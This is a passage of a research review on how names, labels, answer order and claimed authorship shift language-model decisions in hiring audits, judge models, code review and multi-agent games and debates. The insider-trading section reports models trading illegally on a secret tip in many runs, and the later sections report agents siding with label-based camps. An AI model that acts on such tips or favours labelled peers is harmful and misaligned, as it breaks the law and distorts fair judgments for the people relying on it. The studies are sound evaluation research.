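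An audit can also mislead if it puts each group's names on different applications. In an extra test, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instruction, and applications with Black names got an average rating of 3.01, compared with 3.43 for those with White names. But the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. Under the original wording, the two sets of applications had already averaged 2.96 and 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under both wordings, the rewording had no measurable effect on the gap.

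### Why the two audits differ

The two audits reached different conclusions but found effects of similar size. Gao and colleagues' gaps can be put on roughly the same scale as the ratings by dividing them by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer. The significant preferences for Black-coded names range from about 0.01 to 0.06 standard deviations on that scale. Vohra and Ravikiran's difference in hiring ratings was 0.04, in the same direction. An effect that small is easier to detect with 24,024 pairs per model than with 480 applications per model.

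The second audit's yes-or-no decisions show almost no gap, so sample size doesn't explain everything. Each racial group received 600 of these decisions in hiring across the five models, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points is about one decision. One likely reason the gap is so small is that all 600 decisions came from the same 12 profiles. If most of those profiles were clearly good enough or clearly not, a name could hardly have changed the outcome. Thousands of different postings probably include more borderline cases, and labels affect multiple-choice answers most when two options are close. Neither audit tested this explanation.

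The two audits also tested different models, with only Qwen3.5-397B in both. It favored Black-coded names by 1.04 points in the first audit, and its ratings leaned slightly the same way in the second, but not significantly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had the largest gap in the first audit, while GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed none.

Both audits mostly tested models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, though real hiring systems may use it. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. This is too little evidence to be conclusive, but it suggests that the audits may overstate the effect in systems that use reasoning. Some recent models probably have a slight preference for Black-coded names, but clearly not all do.

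### From the name to the summary to the decision

Some hiring systems use a model to summarize a résumé before a person or another model evaluates it. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) examined in *Bias in the Tails* whether the applicant's name affects the summary. They built 1,073 résumés from official US descriptions of job tasks and matched them to real postings. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job.

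The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the fourth sentence sometimes did. For a job as chief executive, Llama credited the same applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's name. A classifier measured how strongly each sentence presented the applicant as acting on their own initiative, and scored the first version 0.08 out of 1 and the second 0.90.

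To see whether such differences affect decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and a Gemma model score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The judges read the résumé, only the fourth sentence of a summary, or the full summary. Suppose that k of an applicant's eight names get a score of at least 6. The flip rate is then the share of the 28 possible pairs of names in which one name passes and the other fails:

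flip rate = k(8 − k) / 28.

If two of the eight names pass, for example, the flip rate is 12/28, or 43%. The table gives the average flip rate and the share of applicants whose highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points. The summaries are Gemma's, which varied most with the name.

| Judge | Text it read | Flip rate | Scores differ by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.6% | 5.4% |
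| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 10.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 4.4% | 8.3% |

Some groups consistently scored higher than others when the judges read the résumé itself. When they read only the fourth sentence, these differences almost disappeared, but each applicant's score varied more with the name, a variation that an audit comparing group averages would miss.

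The judges' scores were about as stable when they read the full summary as when they read the résumé, so the problem mainly affects readers who rely on the final verdict and skip the facts. The exception is the tenth of applicants whose fourth sentence varied most in how much initiative it credited them with. Among these applicants, 15.2% had scores that differed by at least two points when the judges read the full summary, compared with 7.2% when they read the résumé.

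Some of the variation occurs even when the name stays the same. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name sharply changed the tone of the fourth sentence, running the model again with the same name also did so. A change of name therefore mostly affects summaries that are already unstable. Nghiem and colleagues suggest generating each summary twice and sending the unstable cases to a person, which doesn't require knowing anyone's race.

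### Indian and Japanese names

Name effects outside the US also differ between models. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models as résumé screeners for 14 jobs in India. It compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, with other surnames and found no significant overall difference.

Individual scores could still differ widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored two equally qualified candidates for a surgeon's job, giving "Rahul Damor", a name from the protected group, 30 out of 100 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70. In other examples, the name from the protected group scored higher. Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so the examples show that large differences occur but not how common they are.

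Roy and colleagues also used first names associated with five ethnic groups in the US. They found 29 significant differences between groups in Nemotron-3-Ultra and none in the other three models. The order of the résumés had a more consistent effect. When comparing two applicants, all four models chose the stronger one more often if that applicant's résumé came second. When it came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek chose the stronger applicant less than half the time. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, coming first was an advantage, so the direction of the effect may differ between hiring systems.

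The preference for women also appears in Japanese. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale. An instruction to ignore the applicant's name and gender did not significantly reduce the difference. Replacing the name with a placeholder, which made the male and female versions identical, almost eliminated it.

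### Company names in an insider-trading test

Names can also affect decisions that aren't about the person or company named. Scheurer and colleagues devised a scenario in which a language model acts as a trading agent for a firm in financial trouble and receives a tip about a secret merger. Researchers measure how often the model trades on the tip, which would be illegal whatever the firm's name.

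Llama-3.3-70B's rate depended heavily on the name of its firm.

| Name of the firm | Runs with illegal trading |
|---|---|
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |

Each figure comes from 300 runs, so random variation would typically move it by no more than about six points in either direction, which is too little to explain a difference of 45 points. Changing the name of the AI agent, its manager or the stock also significantly changed the rates for Llama and DeepSeek-V3.1. Rewording the scenario generally had a larger effect than changing names.

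The names made no difference to GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to trade on the tip in every version. Llama was much less consistent in its choice, so a name could more easily affect the result.

The 45-point difference also can't be compared directly with the gaps in hiring, because it is between two individual names. A hiring audit averages over many names in each group, so the effects of particular names can cancel out. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit shows little sign of such hidden effects, since leaving out any one of the 40 names barely changed the main results. But a misconduct test that uses only one company name doesn't average over names, so with Llama, the choice of name alone could have made the reported rate 43% or 88%.

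## Does a judge model score the same text differently when its author or place changes?

The best language-model judges of 2026 rarely change their verdict when two answers swap places. Typed decision models still do, and so do many judges when the texts are difficult or long. Author labels also shift the scores that recent judges give a text, usually by less than a tenth of the scale. Shifts that small seldom change which of two answers wins, so a test that counts only changed winners can miss them.

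### Swapping two answers

In pairwise judging, a judge model reads a question and two answers, labeled A and B in the order shown, and picks the better one. Developers use the results to compare chatbots or choose between drafts. An answer's quality doesn't depend on whether it comes first, so the same answer should win in either order.

If one answer is better, a judge that picks a different winner when the order is swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders. Shaik and colleagues point out that position bias therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy. The bias can still produce the wrong winner when one chatbot's answers always come first.

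Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, a different team from the developers of PriDe, described this bias in 2023 in the paper that introduced MT-Bench. Peiyi Wang and colleagues then found that the order of the answers could change how the models ranked. According to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), that study and a later one by Shi and colleagues found flip rates between 25% and 50%.

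### Older judges, newer judges and typed decision models

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave eight typed decision models and seven language models the same judging prompts. They adapted their tests from CALM, a 2025 benchmark of judge biases. The position test used 439 questions, ranging from code to role play, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The language models wrote a short explanation before their verdict, which typed models cannot do. Every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order of the answers and the names of the assistants.

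The table gives the number of verdicts per 100 that changed, minus the number that changed when the researchers repeated the prompt unchanged. The last column comes from a test with famous model names, discussed below.

| Judge | Kind | Answers swapped | Famous names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Typed | 8 | 2 |
| Perplexity Decider | Typed | 8 | 4 |
| D1 | Typed | 12 | 8 |
| Clef | Typed | 14 | 5 |
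| Solar Decide | Typed | 15 | 8 |
| Kev | Typed | 19 | 15 |
| Clef Flash | Typed | 19 | 7 |
| Tev1 | Typed | 24 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older language model | 37 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | Older language model | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 language model | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 language model | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2026 language model | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 language model | 6 | 6 |
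| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 language model | 6 | 1 |

Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval lies above 5 in 100. All eight typed models and both older language models meet this criterion for position bias, and none of the 2026 language models do. The result is unclear for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, because their intervals (2 to 9 and 2 to 10 in 100) include 5.

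Judge models differ in which answer position they favor. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o strongly favored the first answer, Solar Decide and D1 favored it less strongly, and Kev and Tev1 favored the second.

A judge can score low in the table and still give unstable verdicts. Swapping the order of the answers changed 14.8% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts and 13.9% of Clef's, so someone who asks for a single verdict runs about the same risk with either model of getting one that a swap would change. But Qwen also changed about 9% of its verdicts when it received an identical prompt again, while Clef changed none.

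Cloudflare built Clef from Qwen3.8-27B, so the conversion may have made the model more sensitive to order, or it may mainly have removed random variation. Lukassen and colleagues cannot say whether the typed models' bias comes from the extra training, the lack of an explanation or the way the verdict is read out.

As in multiple-choice tests, close decisions change most easily. Across most of the CALM tests, the typed models flipped 30% of the verdicts they had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

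Some irrelevant cues still affect newer judges. CALM used a model to rewrite the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. With these rewrites, the typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the typical 2026 language model's from 97% to 30%. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so tone might not explain the entire drop. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer biased five of the eight typed models but none of the 2026 language models.

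### Where position bias remains

Norman and colleagues tested 21 language-model judges in March and April 2026. For 17 of them, they measured the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. The table gives flip rates on MT-Bench, where the correct verdict is a human preference, and on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
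|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

These results support Lukassen and colleagues' finding of a decline, but show that it is uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are very stable even on the harder benchmark. GLM-5, released in the same month as both, flips on more than a fifth of its pairs. The rates include random changes, so they somewhat overstate the effect of order. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the results might have been different with full reasoning.

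Repeating a prompt does not reveal the problem. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the highest flip rate.

Norman and colleagues measure how strongly each judge favors one place by taking the share of comparisons won by the answer marked A and finding its distance from 0.5. The scores range from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The highest score is hard to reconcile with the flip rates. Without ties, a judge's score cannot exceed half its flip rate, because each place wins once when the judge picks the same answer in both orders. This would limit Qwen 3 8B to 0.095. Ties, which MT-Bench allows, may explain the difference, but the flip rates are easier to interpret.

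A model with a low score can still change many of its verdicts, as can a model with a low RStd. MiniMax M2.7 scores only 0.020 but changes 18.1% of its verdicts on the same benchmark.

The effect of order depends on the task as much as on the model. *BayesJudge* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare summaries of news articles in both orders. Its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second for 794 of these, and whichever came first for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference for either position on the same data.

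*FiRE* (2026) tests judge models on translations from English to Chinese. More than 30% of their verdicts on faithfulness, fluency and style changed when the order of the translations changed. Judges that reason before answering were generally more consistent.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports the most extreme figure. GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of long texts in both orders, and in one dataset it chose the same position both times for 78.7% of the pairs. Random guessing would do this half the time. But GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and the rates varied greatly between models and datasets.

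### "Your own" and "another language model"

A judge model might also favor its own answers. To study this, researchers have to separate the effect of the text from the effect of naming its author, because a model may score its own answers higher even without an author label, either because it rates their style highly or because they are better.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided differences in style by using no generated text. Ten models were given the same pool of 200 one-sentence story ideas, and each picked 20 that would work together in a story. Each model did this 30 times. Their choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made them 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

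The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But other judges also scored some of those selections highly, especially Kimi K2.6's. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. After these changes, the average preference for a judge's own work was 0.003 points. Individual judges still differed considerably, so some may have had a preference even though the average was near zero.

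Chae and colleagues next paired a judge's own selections with selections from another model that the judge had given almost the same scores. They showed the judge each selection separately, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The table gives the average scores.

| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
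| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

They analyzed the scores with the model

score = β₀ + β_L · label + β_A · author + β_LA · (label × author) + judge + selection,

where "label" is 1 if the label attributes the selection to the judge, "author" is 1 if the judge really made it, and the last two terms allow for strict judges and good selections. The table gives the same estimates as the fitted model. The effect of the label is β_L = 4.91 − 4.48 = 0.43 points, while that of real authorship is β_A = 4.50 − 4.48 = 0.02. The interaction β_LA is −0.01, so the label works equally well when it is false.

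All ten judges scored text higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as someone else's. Compared with their scores for unlabeled text, six judges gave higher scores to text labeled as their own and lower scores to text labeled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for text labeled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for text labeled as someone else's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but more for text labeled as someone else's.

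The effect was smaller in a follow-up with full research proposals. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.196 points on a ten-point scale. The label raised the novelty and excitement scores by similar amounts, but it lowered the feasibility score by 0.116 points.

### Changing only the filename

In 2026, leading economics journals began using an AI tool to check papers before publication. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested whether a document's filename could affect such assessments. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four of Popov's documents from 0 to 10. The filenames included "Document.md", "Document_from_Chen.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md", and each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times. The software cut off the names of uploaded files, so Popov included each filename in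 the prompt.

Compared with a neutral name or "Sergey", names of AI models lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's scores by an average of 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, but raised Claude's by 0.12. The judges didn't consistently favor their own family's name. These differences are only 1% to 2% of the scale and too small to see in a single reply, since Claude's repeated scores for the same input often differed by more.

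For individual documents, the effect could be much larger. Claude scored a book extract 0.56 points lower under its own name than under its rivals' names, but scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher. In a small follow-up test, Claude's name raised the exam answer's score when the text was in the prompt but lowered it when the model opened the text as an uploaded file. A test of one document in one setup could therefore wrongly predict the direction of the effect for another document or setup.

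Popov then had the three model families write 90 texts. All three judges scored the texts 0.11 to 0.13 points higher under human names than under the names of AI models.

This second experiment also separates a judge's preference for its own writing from its reaction to its name. Popov measured the preference by comparing scores for texts with a neutral filename, adjusting for how strict each judge was and how well each writer wrote. To test the reaction to names, Popov took texts written by the judge's own model family and labelled them with either that family's name or a rival's.

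| Judge | Preference for its own family's writing | Effect of its own family's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02, not significant |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

The writing mattered more than the label in Popov's study, while Chae and colleagues found the opposite. The tasks probably account for much of this difference. Popov's judges read full texts, in which each family's style was visible, whereas the story selections contained no style to recognize. The selection study also explicitly labeled the work as the judge's own, while a judge that sees a filename with "Claude" in it has to infer the connection. Together, the studies suggest that some judges favor their own writing and that a label can have a separate effect, but neither shows how large the two effects are in ordinary use.

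### A name on a piece of code

In a small experiment posted on an online forum, three open-weight models reviewed 63 short Python functions, each in a correct version and one with a bug. The models had to choose between merging the code, which would waste two hours if it contained a bug, and testing it first, which would take three minutes. For each version, only a line naming the author changed.

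The reviewing models ranked authors differently. Naming any author made gpt-oss-120b less likely to merge code, and the names of Gemma models had the strongest effect, changing 34 of 126 decisions from merging to testing. Qwen3.6-27B was more likely to merge code attributed to a Claude model, and least likely to merge code attributed to its own family.

A reviewer that might miss bugs could reasonably consider an author's track record, so these names, unlike the letter on an exam option, may be relevant. But track record can't explain all of the effect, because an invented model name, which has no track record, made Qwen more likely to merge when the instructions were in English and slightly less likely when they were in Polish. The experiment is also limited because step-by-step reasoning was off and a person checked only ten of the 63 items.

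### Why famous names rarely change the winner

The last column of the first table seems to contradict these studies. Lukassen and colleagues replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names throughout the prompt. They gave the worse answer the name of a strong current model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer the name of an old model, such as Llama-2-7B. By their rule, the names biased three typed models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but none of the 2026 language models.

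Differences between model generations cannot explain the contradiction, because both this test and Popov's included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose scores changed with the filename.

One explanation is that the tests compare different labels. In the pairwise test, both answers carry the name of an AI model, so if a judge marks down all AI text slightly, it marks both answers down equally and the winner stays the same. The labels can change the winner only if the judge treats the two model names differently. In Popov's first experiment, a judge's scores for text under its own name and under its rivals' names differed by at most 0.10 points on average. The pairwise test also never told a judge that an answer was its own, which was the label with the largest average effect on scores.

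The tests also measure different things. A label can change every score a judge gives, but it changes the winner only when the two answers' scores are close. Suppose the differences between the two scores are spread evenly from −2 to +2 points. If a label raises one answer by 0.2 points relative to the other, the winner changes in 0.2/4, or 5%, of pairs, which is the threshold above which Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias. A shift of 0.43 points, the size of the effect in the story selections, would change the winner in about 11% of pairs. A pairwise test would probably detect an effect that large if one answer were marked as the judge's own.

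Famous names moved the typed models' probabilities by more than 0.10 on a fifth of the prompts where the verdict stayed the same.

Among the five 2026 language models, famous names probably sway Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts somewhat, while any effect on the other four is small in this kind of comparison. Famous names changed 6 in 100 of Haiku's verdicts, with an interval from 3 to 10, and the share of its verdicts for the answer with the famous name rose by 10 percentage points. For the other four, that share changed by between −3 and +1 points.

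Direct scoring is riskier when a fixed cutoff turns the score into a decision. If a journal rejects every paper that scores below 5.0, a filename that lowers scores by 0.2 is enough to get a 5.1 paper rejected. The code reviewers faced a similar cutoff between merging and testing, which may be why a name could change so many of their decisions.

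## What happens when agents are told who their peers are?

Groups of AI agents often split into camps when each agent can see which model family the others belong to, even though nothing in the task rewards taking sides. In the experiment that tested this most directly, the camps followed the visible labels even when the labels were false, and no camps formed without labels. In debates, labels that show which answer is an agent's own and which is a peer's mostly make agents defer to their peers too easily. Hiding the labels removes both effects, but it can make a team less accurate when one member knows more than the others.

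### Two voting games

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes two games for groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents. The agents ran on three to five families of open-weight models, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS.

In the leader election, every agent votes each round for one agent to represent the group, then sends its vote and a short message to two other agents it chooses. The group wins if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In the exclusion game, agents vote to remove each other, and each removal requires about two thirds of the votes. The group wins once the number of remaining agents is no larger than the smallest family was at the start. In both games, all the agents win or lose together.

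The researchers compared four conditions and ran each setup 50 times. Without labels, agents saw only handles such as "agent_3". With true labels, they saw "agent_3 (Qwen)" and also learned their own family. With shuffled labels, every agent had the wrong family's name. In the neutral condition, colors such as teal and coral replaced the family names, in both matched and shuffled versions.

When the researchers asked agents with false labels which model family they belonged to, the agents repeated the label in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%.

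### Measuring whether votes follow labels

To detect camps, the researchers built an agreement graph for each run. It has an arrow from agent i to agent j if i ever sent j its vote, with the weight

w(i → j) = (times j's next vote matched the vote i had sent) / (times i sent j its vote).

If agent_1 writes to agent_2 in five rounds, and after four of them agent_2 votes the same way in the next round, the weight is 0.8. The researchers then checked whether these weights were higher between agents with the same label than between agents with different labels.

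They also ran an algorithm that finds communities, meaning clusters of agents that often agree, without using the labels. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how well the communities match the labels:

AMI = (I − E) / (M − E).

Here I is the mutual information, or how much you learn about an agent's label from knowing its community. E is the average value of I for random communities of the same sizes, and M is an upper limit that I reaches only when the communities match the labels exactly. AMI is therefore 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

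Suppose three of six agents are labeled Gemma and three Qwen. If the communities match the labels exactly, AMI is 1. If one Gemma and one Qwen swap communities, AMI is −0.11, because any random split into two groups of three matches the labels at least that well.

### Camps form along the visible label

The researchers called a group factional only if both the weights and the communities followed the labels significantly. All 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names met this test, and none of the 12 without labels did. The table gives the AMI for nine agents from three families of equal size.

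| What agents saw | Grouping compared with the communities | Leader election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Visible labels | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Colors matched to families | True families | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled colors | Visible labels | 0.28 | 0.95 |
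| Shuffled colors | True families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

In all 12 experiments with shuffled labels, the camps followed the false labels rather than the models' true families. If similarity between models had caused the camps, they would still have followed the true families, because shuffling changes the labels but not the models. Experiments with only true labels couldn't show whether the labels or the similarity caused the camps, because two Qwen agents also share a writing style and habits of reasoning, and might vote alike for that reason.

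The camps also matched the true families significantly in two of those 12. Both had nine agents in families of four, three and two. When every agent in such a group gets a false label, all the members of one family must get the same one, so the labels partly follow the true families.

The color results show that even a neutral label, without the reputation of a model's name, can divide a group if several agents share it. Unique handles such as "agent_3", which every agent had in every condition, produced no camps on their own.

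The games may be less neutral than they look. In the election, agents are told that the leader will speak for the group to humans and relay the humans' orders, which might make them care who wins. The exclusion game ends when the number of agents left equals the size of the smallest family, so a family could plan to be the survivors. In one run, an agent with a false Gemma label proposed removing a "Gpt" agent, which would cut that group from three to two and keep the others at three. Agents may therefore use labels partly as a convenient basis for a plan. But groups with labels did worse, so the labels did not help them coordinate.

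### What the camps cost

The table compares groups that saw true family names with groups that saw no labels. In the last task, each group answered a question from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The agents elected a leader, whose answer counted as the group's.

| Task | Agents | Success without labels | Success with labels | Extra rounds | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
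| Leader election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 42% | 76% |
| Leader election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 46% | 82% |
| Leader election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 38% | 86% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 16% | 37% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 9% | 35% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | not estimated | 14% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 82% | 75% | 31% | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 72% | 64% | 15% | 9% |

Across the two games, groups with labels used about 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens on average, and success fell from 96% to 81%. The success rates leave out the exclusion game with 25 agents, which almost no group won. More than 40% of the drop comes from the exclusion game with 12 agents, so the average overstates the drop in easier settings.

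One GPQA-Diamond run shows how a label can lead to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent had the correct answer, B, but voted for another Qwen agent that had chosen C, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. After two Qwen agents sent it the answer C, it switched to C. The agent it had voted for won the election with seven of the nine votes, and the group answered C.

### Do stronger models take sides?

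The models in these games were fairly small and all open-weight. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 OpenAI and three Claude models and found that the effect of a group label depends on the model and the stakes. Chen put agents into groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. Each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another, and Chen measured favoritism as the difference between the two amounts.

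When agents lost nothing by giving points away, a bare label produced 6.2 points of favoritism in GPT-4.1-mini and 9.6 in GPT-5.6-terra. When agents could keep points for themselves, these figures fell to 1.8 and 2.3. GPT-6-astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism in either version. Agents also lost nothing by voting in the leader election, so that game resembles the version in which labels had large effects.

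A model that is fair on its own might still adopt favoritism from others. When Chen gave agents an invented history in which each group had favored itself, GPT-6-astra showed 5.6 points of favoritism, Sonnet 5.5 showed 5.7, and Opus 5.5 showed 0.8. With a history of even splits, all three were close to zero. When an agent's own group had favored the other group, all the models did so too. Chen concludes that agents copy the behavior they have seen and use the label to extend it to strangers.

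### "Self" and "peer" in a debate

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. The usual prompt labels one earlier answer as the agent's own and the rest as other agents' opinions. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measures how these labels affect an agent that disagrees with a single peer. The paper defines conformity as the probability that the agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy as the probability that it keeps its own.

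They describe an agent's beliefs by giving each possible answer k a positive number α_k. The agent chooses answer k with probability α_k divided by the sum of all the α's. After reading the two earlier answers, it adds a weight w_self to its own answer and w_peer to its peer's. If T is the new total, then

conformity = (α_peer + w_peer) / T,

obstinacy = (α_own + w_self) / T.

The gap between them splits into two parts:

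conformity − obstinacy = (α_peer − α_own) / T + (w_peer − w_self) / T.

The first term is the belief difference, which reflects how plausible the agent already found each answer. The second is the identity bias, which depends only on who gave each answer. Choi and colleagues estimate it by subtracting the gap without identity labels from the gap with them, and call the result the identity bias coefficient. A positive value means the agent gives too much weight to its peer.

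In this invented example, an agent starts with α = 5 for answer A, 3 for B and 2 for C. It has answered A, and its peer has answered B.

| | With identity labels | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Weight added to its own answer, A | 1 | 3 |
| Weight added to the peer's answer, B | 5 | 3 |
| New total, T | 16 | 16 |
| Obstinacy | 6/16 = 37.5% | 8/16 = 50% |
| Conformity | 8/16 = 50% | 6/16 = 37.5% |
| Gap | +12.5 points | −12.5 points |

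The agent originally found A more plausible, but with labels it is more likely to switch to B. The belief difference is −12.5 points (−2/16) in both cases. The identity bias is 25 points (4/16), which equals the difference between the two gaps.

### What anonymization changed

Choi and colleagues anonymized debates by labeling both answers only as agents' opinions and listing them in random order. They tested five models on four benchmarks. The identity bias coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations, and both exceptions came from Mistral-7B.

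The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU's professional medicine questions. With labels, it switched to its peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Anonymization reduced the gap to 2.4 points.

A gap near zero is unsurprising because the agents were copies of the same model. Their answers have the same average quality, so an agent that reads them without labels and in random order has no reason to prefer its own or its peer's. The result therefore confirms that the labels caused the deference, but it doesn't show that the agent became better at judging arguments.

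The disagreements in which one agent was right and the other wrong provide better evidence. In these cases, the Qwen agents abandoned a right answer for a wrong one 64.3% less often after anonymization, but corrected a wrong answer only 14.9% less often.

Even so, the accuracy of the debates barely changed. Choi and colleagues argue that their model predicts this. If every agent gives the right answer with probability 60%, the answers it reads are also right 60% of the time on average, so giving them more weight leaves the expected probability of a right answer at 60%. But their model treats answers as votes and leaves out the arguments behind them, so it can't rule out gains from a debate in which agents weigh arguments well.

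The term "bias" also fits groups of identical copies better than groups of different models. Equal weights make sense for copies because both answers come from the same source. A different model's answer can contain information that the agent lacks, so giving it extra weight may be reasonable.

### Model names and authority titles

Labels can change how agents take part in a discussion as well as whom they support. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, seven different models planned a food delivery app together. Two judge models checked each message for five behaviors, such as giving someone a task, agreeing with someone by name or listing specific technologies. The rates of these behaviors make up an agent's profile. The cosine similarity of two profiles is 1 when they contain the same mix of behaviors and 0 when they share none.

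The average similarity between agents was 0.56 with neutral names such as "Agent-A" and 0.77 with real model names, close to the 0.85 for a group of identical models. Each figure comes from 21 runs. With real names, the agents also talked more about technology and spent less time delegating and agreeing, but no model came to dominate. The study did not measure the quality of the plans, so it can't show whether the loss of variety did any harm.

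This result doesn't necessarily contradict the voting games, where model names divided agents, because the games measured whom agents voted with and this study measured what kind of messages they wrote. Agents can split into voting camps and still all argue in the same way.

Job titles also affect discussions. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had an agent called "General Public" discuss with a titled agent which of two texts was better, testing nine titles on GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. On one dataset, GPT-4o's "General Public" agent moved 2 to 3 percentage points toward the verdict of a judge, foreman or manager over the first four turns. It moved 7 to 8 points when the title suggested expertise or personal respect, such as specialist or mentor. The paper reports the same pattern for DeepSeek R1, but its shifts on that dataset were about 10 and 11 points for the two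 groups of titles, so the difference is clear only in GPT-4o.

In a second experiment, the researchers took finished conversations between two untitled agents and changed only the second speaker's name. With GPT-4o, the second speaker shared the first speaker's verdict 91.3% of the time when it had no title. That fell to 65.0% when it was named "Expert" and 53.8% when it was named "Judge". *Belief in Authority* concludes that titles work mainly by making the titled agent hold its position while the other agent stays flexible. When the titled agent rated both texts equally, it had no influence.

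### When identity is useful evidence

Hiding an identity label removes useful information if the label accurately indicates who is likely to be right. Choi and colleagues looked for this loss by giving one agent in a medical debate the persona of a doctor. Anonymization reduced how often the other agents adopted the doctor's answer from 52% to 35%, and a general assistant's from 64% to 43%, a drop of about a third in each case. But both personas were right about 80% of the time, so the "doctor" label was no help in judging who was more likely to be right. The samples may also have been small, since the percentages could come from as few as 23 disagreements with the doctor and 14 with the assistant.

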